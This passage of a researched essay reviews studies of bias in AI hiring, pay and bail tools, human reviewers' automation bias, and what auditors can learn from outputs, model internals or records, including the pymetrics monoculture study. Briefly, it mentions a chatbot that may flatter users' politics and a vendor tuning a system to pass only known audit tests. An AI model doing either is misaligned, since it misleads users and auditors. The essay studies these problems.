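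Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a pay gap too. They had five LLMs estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version.

A plausible explanation is that training has made models careful about whom they reject, since rejection is a familiar test of prejudice, while their salary estimates draw on text about a world where men earn more. An auditor would have concluded that these models favour women after testing only hiring, or men after testing only pay.

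The wording of the résumé also affects the salary. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When they used the same wording for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap came from the adjectives, and whether that counts as sex discrimination depends on whether one thinks applicants choose such words freely.

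The wording of the job advert can have a similar effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that can run on an ordinary computer. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. However, the adverts aimed at men also had different job titles, such as "Senior Sales Strategist", and the researchers stated each candidate's sex or race directly instead of implying it with a name. The small gaps that Gao and colleagues found with a simple prompt may not carry over to a company's hiring software, because Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps once they made their prompts more realistic.

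Language models also favored female names in a Japanese setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese on 60 résumés converted to the standard Japanese format. The models scored female names an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although women hold only about 11 percent of managerial jobs in Japan. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's sex barely reduced the gap, but removing the name nearly eliminated it. Removing the name also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its content filter.

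The sharpest contradiction comes from *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), which tested a different kind of system. It used three embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The models favored White names in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. They favored men's names in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. These percentages count tests with a statistically significant difference and don't measure how large the differences were.

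An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so the training that teaches chatbots to give unprejudiced answers may not make it less biased. The models may also have penalised rare names as well as Black ones. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. A company that used such a model would disadvantage Black applicants whether the cause was race or rarity, but the remedy might differ.

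Averages by race or sex alone can hide a disadvantage for one combination of the two. Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men's names were not favored over white men's names in any test. Keita and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An employer that checked such a model only for bias against women would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

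### Recruiters and a recommender in Denmark

All of these audits used invented applicants. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used records of real recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of candidates from a recommender, an AI system that scores how well each CV matches the job. They can use the list or skip it.

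The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each group of vacancies, it divides the selection rate for women with a CV in the database by the rate for men, which works like an impact ratio. For the recommender, it counts the top names on the list as selected, up to the number the recruiter went on to contact.

| Who selects | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
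| The recommender alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who used the list, then searched further | 0.85 |

The recommender was clearly less favourable to women than the recruiters were. Kaya and Bogers think it may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see candidates' names and photos. Jobindex has since hidden both from its recruiters, along with age and sex.

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the recommender, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The recommender's own ratio was 0.71 on the vacancies where they used it, which implies about 0.68 on those where they didn't. So the two sets of vacancies differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter intervened, and the combination's advantage over recruiters alone was only 0.04. The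 recruiters' lead over the recommender is much better supported, since it appears in both sets.

None of these ratios accounts for qualifications. If most vacancies are for electricians, a fair recruiter will contact more men. But one would not expect that alone to produce the pattern within occupations. Women wrote 64 percent of the CVs in childcare, yet recruiters contacted them at only 0.73 times the men's rate. In executive management, where men wrote 75 percent of the CVs, women's rate was 1.39 times the men's. Some of what looks like bias within an occupation may be recruiters trying to balance the numbers of men and women on their lists.

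### Screening people the company doesn't know

A hiring algorithm that learns from past choices tends not to suggest unfamiliar kinds of candidates. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tried to change this with an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose prospects were uncertain. They used recruitment records from a Fortune 500 company.

Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people from familiar universities and found 20 percent worth hiring, but has interviewed only 20 people from other universities and found three, or 15 percent. An ordinary model ranks candidates from the familiar universities higher. But the 15 percent estimate is very rough, with a standard error of about 8 points, compared with about 1 point for the 20 percent. If the algorithm adds one standard error to each estimate, the candidates from other universities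 lead, 23 percent to 21. If the company then interviews some of them and they turn out badly, their estimate becomes more precise and the amount added to it shrinks.

In the study, this approach selected a more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters had, and its candidates were more likely to be hired. An ordinary prediction model also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both algorithms used the same company's records, so the difference came from what their designers had asked for. However, people decided who was hired, and the company's interviewers may have had biases that neither algorithm could detect.

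In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to be in the job after a month. Of those given a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Random assignment makes this a much cleaner comparison than the Danish one. But it is mainly evidence that an AI can draw out useful information, and the average rate of offers can rise even if the gap between groups widens.

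### Models that prefer their own writing

LLMs can also favour résumés they wrote themselves, a bias that no recruiter could share. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. The researchers had several LLMs rewrite the résumés, then asked each LLM to judge the results. Most of the models strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

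In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If the people who wrote their own résumés were a protected group, the impact ratio would be between 0.63 and 0.81.

The models were less consistent when choosing between résumés written by different LLMs. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those from other models, but GPT-4o did not do so reliably, so GPT-4o may favour machine-polished prose in general. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or having several models vote, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 percent.

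The nearest human equivalent to an LLM's preference for machine writing is probably a recruiter's liking for people with similar tastes. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities. But those interviewers differed from firm to firm, whereas thousands of employers may use the same LLM. A correspondence test that swaps names would also miss the LLM's bias, because it gives both applicants the same text. If older or poorer applicants use LLMs less, the preference would disadvantage them without any reference to age or income.

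### Which machines, compared with whom

The bail models and the Danish recommender, which discriminated more than people, had learned from the results of earlier choices by officials or recruiters. The general-purpose LLMs in the audit by Gao and colleagues had not learned from any one employer's hiring records, and most of them had a smaller racial gap than employers but a larger gender gap. A company that trained an LLM on its own past hiring might well reproduce its old bias. The audit also provides no direct evidence about commercial products such as Workday's screening software. In June 2026 a US judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

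Many decisions have no human baseline. Nobody asked recruiters to set pay for the 2,484 résumés given to the LLMs, so we can't tell whether the models' pay gap of 1 to 3 percent is larger or smaller than the recruiters' would be. Gerszberg and colleagues point out that full-time working women in the United States earn 84 cents for every dollar paid to men, but that figure compares people in different jobs, while the models' gap is between identical résumés. A study of the hiring-test company pymetrics also has no human baseline for the racial gaps it found.

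An employer could create its own baseline by giving its recruiters and its software the same files under different names. Most of the work would be in testing the recruiters. If they normally accept a quarter of applicants, the employer would need their decisions on about 6,700 files with each type of name to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points in acceptance rates.

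## Whether human reviewers correct a biased system or copy it

An employer whose hiring software is biased can still say that a person checks every recommendation. In a survey cited in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Governments rely on the same safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight.

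Human review as a safeguard depends on reviewers being able to spot bad recommendations and overruling the system for good reasons. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer who overrules ten at random will, on average, correct one mistake and reverse nine correct recommendations, which leaves 82 right. Review improves the results only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong. To improve them, a reviewer who catches five of the ten mistakes must overrule fewer than five of the 90 correct recommendations.

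### Picking candidates with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose more candidates from one group than the other.

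Each participant did this four times, once alone and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on three real embedding models, the kind that had favoured white names in Wilson and Caliskan's audit. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| The AI's recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
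|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no racial preference on their own reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices when the AI was severely biased towards non-white candidates.

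The four qualified candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable for a participant to let the AI break the tie. Each participant also saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, and nobody can detect a three-in-four preference from one shortlist. The employer could find the bias by adding up a year of decisions, but a reviewer who considers one vacancy at a time has little chance of noticing it. The experiment does not show that people would follow an AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate.

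### Mistakes that outlast the machine

People also copy mistakes they can see. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease that anyone could diagnose. Volunteers looked at images of dark and light cells and had to call a sample positive if, for example, most of its cells were dark. A fictitious AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40 percent dark cells, which it always got wrong.

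In one experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. They misjudged the samples with 40 percent dark cells this often:

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without the AI, then with it | 7% | 37% |

Practising without the AI first did not protect people from copying its mistake, even though the practice had shown they could do the task. Those who started with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. In another experiment, the error rate fell more after the AI was removed, from 35 to 18 percent, but people who had never used the AI were wrong only 5 percent of the time.

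About 81 percent of the 197 participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but this evidently did not lead them to reject the advice every time it was wrong. The participants were not doctors, no patient depended on them, and the second half of the experiment came straight after the first, so the experiment cannot show how long the copied error would last in a hospital.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a machine could amplify a small human bias. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on those answers classified groups as sad 65 percent of the time.

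New participants then gave their own answer for each group, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. They had shown no overall bias before seeing the model's answers. Over 300 rounds, the share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51 percent in the first block to 61 percent in the last. No such drift occurred when participants saw other people's answers instead. Those answers were less biased than the model's, and participants were also less willing to adopt them, changing their minds in 11 percent of disagreements with a person and 33 percent with the AI.

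The model increased the bias because the human answers were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad. With no real pattern to learn, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. The hiring model that accepted nobody from group B turned a partial bias into a total one in much the same way. Officials' decisions are often inconsistent too, as the asylum figures show, so models trained on them may also increase any bias in them.

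The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent showed white men. Participants shown line-ups of six people picked the white man as the most likely financial manager 32 percent of the time before seeing these pictures and 38 percent of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

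People can also learn good judgement from a machine. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced participants just as strongly, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

Unlike feedback through crime records, which changes a system's data, this loop changes the people who are supposed to check the system. It supports premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that people lack an unbiased standpoint, in a way the older psychology could not, because a reviewer may have acquired a bias from the system under review. It also makes Longino's kind of criticism harder, because colleagues who use the same software may come to share its assumptions. An office that wants to compare its caseworkers with the software should therefore measure their decisions before installing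 it.

### Showing reviewers how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model reaches its recommendation notice when the reasoning goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two facts about an apartment or eight.

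The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well for ordinary apartments but badly overvalued one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula that caused this mistake corrected it less than participants who saw only the prediction. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped.

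The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they told some participants in their last experiment that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This does not undermine Rudin's case for readable models, because a defence lawyer with a week to study three rules has time that a clerk with a queue of files does not. But a model that is easier to investigate may still be no easier to supervise case by case.

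Explanations written by LLMs have had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making people's decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on the wrong predictions at least as much as on the right ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

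*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right about 60 percent of the time. People who saw only its predictions therefore did worse than they would have by copying every one. People who saw explanations did better than the AI but still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

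The kind of task may account for much of the difference. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but has nothing on the page to check when an explanation says that an applicant will probably miss payments. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations seldom help because they rarely let people verify the answer. Giving people something to verify is not always enough. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations with links to sources have reduced overreliance in some studies, although few participants inspected the sources.

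### Judges who overrule the score

Most of these participants trusted the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise it less. It can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

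Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants and jailed them instead. One plausible reason is that people notice the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a defendant is jailed needlessly.

Judges have also overruled scores unevenly. Green cites Albright's study of bail in Kentucky and work by Stevenson and Doleac as evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Suppose there are 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and the scores recommend releasing 70 from each group. If judges overrule 20 of the release recommendations for Black defendants and 10 of those for white defendants, they release 50 Black defendants and 60 white defendants, creating a gap that wasn't in the recommendations.

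Judges may know relevant facts that a score leaves out (COMPAS, for example, omits the seriousness of the current charge), so unequal treatment of defendants with equal scores does not by itself prove prejudice. But Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared New York defendants of equal risk, and their estimates make it unlikely that such facts explain all of the unequal treatment. Green concludes that introducing scores has widened racial disparities in pretrial detention.

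A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence on whether a score helps. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment for each case. The judge made every decision. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched how the defendant would have behaved without cash bail, the money a defendant must pay to go free before trial. Receiving the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions made by the risk score or an LLM alone would have been less accurate than the judge's.

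This need not conflict with the finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could choose better than New York's judges. The trial tested one risk assessment with one judge, whereas their simulation assumed that courts would follow a model trained on that city's records. A better model will not help much if judges ignore it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on criminal courts and finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

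### When people defer and when they refuse

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use a system even when it would do better. It tends to appear after people have seen the system fail, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left the odd apartments until the end of their first experiment. They also cite studies in which people resisted letting an algorithm decide alone but accepted its help if they could change the result. But when people know nothing about a prediction's quality, they may follow it more readily if they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

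Automation bias is more likely when a system is usually right and its mistakes do not stand out. Vicente and Matute's volunteers copied more errors as they got used to the AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had taken from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age did.

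A busy recruiter who must justify every disagreement with the system in writing is likely to show automation bias, while a judge who has decided bail for 20 years and remembers one disastrous release is more likely to show algorithm aversion. The same person can show both by accepting bad advice that looks ordinary and rejecting good advice that feels wrong.

This makes the number of overrides a poor measure of how well people review decisions. Green notes that several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a reviewer who overruled ten recommendations at random would look independent by that standard while making the results worse.

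### Whether required review makes a bad system acceptable

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in COMPAS risk scores but allowed courts to use them in sentencing if judges kept their discretion. If judges cannot reliably correct the scores, their discretion does not resolve those concerns. Oversight may also shift blame from the agency leaders who chose the system to the clerk or judge who signed off on the result.

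Reviewers may also start answering a different question without noticing. Green cites experiments in which a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge who is supposed to balance risk against the harm of jail may therefore mostly decide whether the risk is high.

Green's argument depends on how badly people review, and defenders of oversight can reply that reviewers would do better under better conditions. Some evidence supports this reply. Green mentions an evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare model in which staff overrode many of the model's errors. The Danish recruiters who searched beyond the recommender's list also ended up with fairer lists, although that comparison was not randomised.

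Having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is a promising remedy. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before seeing the AI's response, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. Judging first may therefore help with the case at hand without protecting a reviewer who uses the same system every day. *Justified or Just Convincing?* also cites studies in which making people think first reduced overreliance but didn't improve their judgement of when to rely on an AI.

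Warnings have had similarly mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their cell task with several kinds of warning. In the first experiment, students who read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong copied its error 13 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for students who read nothing about its accuracy. In the third, a general warning made little difference while the AI was on. People who had read it were wrong 32 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those who had not. People working alone were wrong only 4 percent of the time.

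After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group was wrong 15 percent of the time and the unwarned group 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning may have helped people recover from the AI's influence, but it did not make them good reviewers while they were using the AI.

The evidence for training is weaker. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. The university's summary reports a 13 percent drop in bias, but the paper found no statistically significant difference in any direct comparison between these participants and those who took the test after choosing. Extra time has not reliably helped either, since the people who took longer over persuasive explanations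 were no more accurate.

Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that its form of human review works, then win public approval before adopting the system. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green does not want governments to abandon human review or ban algorithms altogether.

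That puts the burden of proof on the agency, which seems right given how often review fails. It also suggests improving the model before the reviewers. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when the recommendations were neutral, and Glickman and Sharot's became more accurate when the algorithm was accurate. But a person may still be the only one to notice that a file contains somebody else's criminal record, so reviewers' poor average performance is no reason to remove human review.

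## Whether outsiders can verify a system instead of trusting it

A reviewer who sees one decision at a time will rarely notice a bias that shows up only across thousands of them, but an auditor who tests the whole system might. People would then have evidence beyond their trust in the company that made the system, though how much depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see.

### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

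Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose the inputs and see the outputs but nothing in between. White-box access opens the model itself, including the numbers inside it, and lets auditors modify it. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, code, design documents and the company's own test results. For a hiring system, the difference is roughly this:

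| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit the same file under different names and count the changed decisions | How the system treats cases nobody thought to try |
| The model itself | Look for an internal representation of sex, remove it and see what changes | Whether the firm chose a sensible target |
| Data and design records | See what the model learned to predict, from whose records, and which faults the firm already knew about | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

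Outputs alone can be enough to verify a simple system. Suppose a credit score has twelve criteria, as SCHUFA's does, with five possible answers to each. That allows about 244 million combinations of answers. But an auditor who knows that the score adds up points can work out every point value with 49 queries, one for a starting applicant and four for each criterion. Without that knowledge, the auditor learns much less from the same queries, because the system might treat some untested combination differently. Casper and colleagues point out that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system behaves without further assumptions. For an LLM that reads applications in prose, the possible inputs are practically endless.

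A company that knows which tests are coming can correct only the system's answers to those tests. Volkswagen did something similar with engine software designed to cheat on emissions tests.

Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that querying it can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. But if a trained classifier cannot predict from the model's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. An auditor could run the same check for an applicant's race. Finding that the classifier can predict race would be less informative, because a model can encode race without using it in the decision.

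*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system, works regardless of what is inside it, and shows how it would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are useful but not enough. For discrimination, outputs matter most because the decisions harm people. But the auditor needs the outputs for actual applicants, and invented test cases may not resemble them. For instance, real patients' records revealed the harm done by the hospital software that predicted cost.

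Companies often object that letting auditors examine a model would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that forbid them to disclose what they see. Secrecy is therefore a better argument against publishing a model than against letting an auditor examine it. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, since "audited" could otherwise mean anything from a few queries to a full inspection.

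### Eighty-two positions at pymetrics

Outsiders seemed to have good reason to rely on the hiring-test company pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scores applicants between 0 and 1 without using their names or résumés, and recommends those above 0.5.

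The company also tried to remove bias from every model. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Under US guidance, adverse impact occurs when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's, by a statistically significant margin. The company's own researchers compared selection rates and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

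*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) then analysed the company's records of real applicants. These covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the findings.

Across all positions combined, the selection rate was 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But US guidance applies the test to each job separately. By that method, 82 of the 772 positions that could be tested (10.6 percent) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47 of 883 (5.3 percent) showed it against Asian applicants.

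An average can easily hide a few positions with large racial disparities. Suppose ten positions, each with its own model, attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants apiece, and every model recommends 58 of the white applicants. Nine of the models each recommend 55 of the Black applicants, and the tenth recommends 30. Across all ten positions, the models recommend 525 of 1,000 Black applicants and 580 of 1,000 white applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.91. For the tenth position alone, it is 0.52.

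Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the result differently. It gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Such strong reversals were probably uncommon at pymetrics, because only about 0.5 percent of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. The averages could hide the problem even if no model favoured Black applicants.

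Whether a gap counts as statistically significant depends on the number of applicants. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together, the test calculates

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

and requires *z* to be at least 1.96. If a model recommends 18 of 30 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is only 0.67, but *z* is 1.55 and the position passes. With 180 of 300 and 120 of 300, the ratio is the same, *z* is 4.9, and the position fails. A small employer's model can therefore have a large gap that no test of that employer alone would establish.

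Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, since some will fail by chance. Before correcting for this, 136 positions, or 17.6 percent, showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The count fell to 82 after a correction that aims to keep false alarms to at most about 5 percent of the positions flagged, or around four of the 82.

The share of people affected is larger than the share of positions. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87 percent went to the 82 positions, while 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The figures differ because some people apply more than once. Someone who sends one of three applications to an affected position counts as an affected applicant, though only a third of their applications are affected. Stanford HAI's summary wrongly reports the share of applications as the share of applicants, stating that 26 percent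 of Black applicants applied to such positions. For Asian applicants, the correct figures are 14.74 percent of applications and 18.53 percent of applicants.

The gaps at these positions were also large. If the 82 models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, or 29 in every 100.

Nobody has established the cause. In an interview, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that ways of playing the games act as proxies for race (Smith 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the employees the models were trained on were not very diverse. Although this vendor had tried to prevent bias, either explanation would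 support premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that systems may learn the biases of the people behind them.

The evidence has important gaps. Only 40 percent of applicants reported their race, so the researchers had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 people of known race, and they think this led them to underestimate the problem. But people who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the results in either direction. The data end in 2022, before employers began using LLMs widely, and a system that scores games may behave differently from one that reads résumés. The records don't show whom employers hired.

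They also don't show who would have done the job well. Adverse impact can start a legal investigation, but deciding whether it amounts to discriminatory bias requires knowing whether the games predict good work. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. The average position received 2,404 applications, and the model would reject about 1,000 of them. Letting 5 percent of those through would give an employer 50 people whose later results could begin to show how the applicants it normally screens out would have performed.

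Even so, the study gives reason to read a clean audit with caution. Another auditor could have confirmed that the pooled ratio was calculated correctly and still missed all 82 positions. According to Smith, Bana thinks buyers tend to take such an audit at face value.

### Rejection by one vendor everywhere

An employer that audits its own hiring sees each applicant once. Because pymetrics gave every applicant a single ID, Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same person across employers. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so a rejected applicant who applied to another company with the same model would get the same score. Few applicants did this, but even different models used the same gameplay from an applicant, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

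Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each position rejected that share independently, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four positions, and about 0.02 percent from all ten. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and found that repeated rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce for every number of applications.

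Some of the excess would occur without a shared vendor, because employers may agree about who is good. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and separate recruiters reject 20 percent of the strong ones and 64 percent of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is 42 percent, but about 8 percent of applicants would be rejected by all four firms, close to the figure for pymetrics. The same recruiters would reject only about 0.6 percent of applicants ten times in a row, so agreement of this kind would account for much less of the 4 percent.

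The researchers tried to rule out such explanations with data from Kline and colleagues' correspondence test of large employers. In that test, repeated rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the vendor's influence from ordinary agreement about quality. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality.

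Researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, a simulation limited applicants to positions connected to the ones they had actually chosen. They then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

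Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms are less harmful than such results suggest. Their paper replies to earlier theoretical critics, including some of the same researchers. Suppose two firms each have one job and share an algorithm that ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Carla. The first firm hires Ana over Ben, and the second hires Ben. Carla is left without a job, but someone would have been even if the firms had used different algorithms. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm cannot increase the number of people who miss out.

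Sharing one algorithm could still change who bears the losses. If every available algorithm ranks some social group last, sharing one guarantees that some group will bear the losses, while using different algorithms might spread them. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but several different ones might by chance. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is obviously more realistic. They add that sharing an algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, since one ranking determines the results. The pymetrics study supports this point, because a single set of records covered 156 employers.

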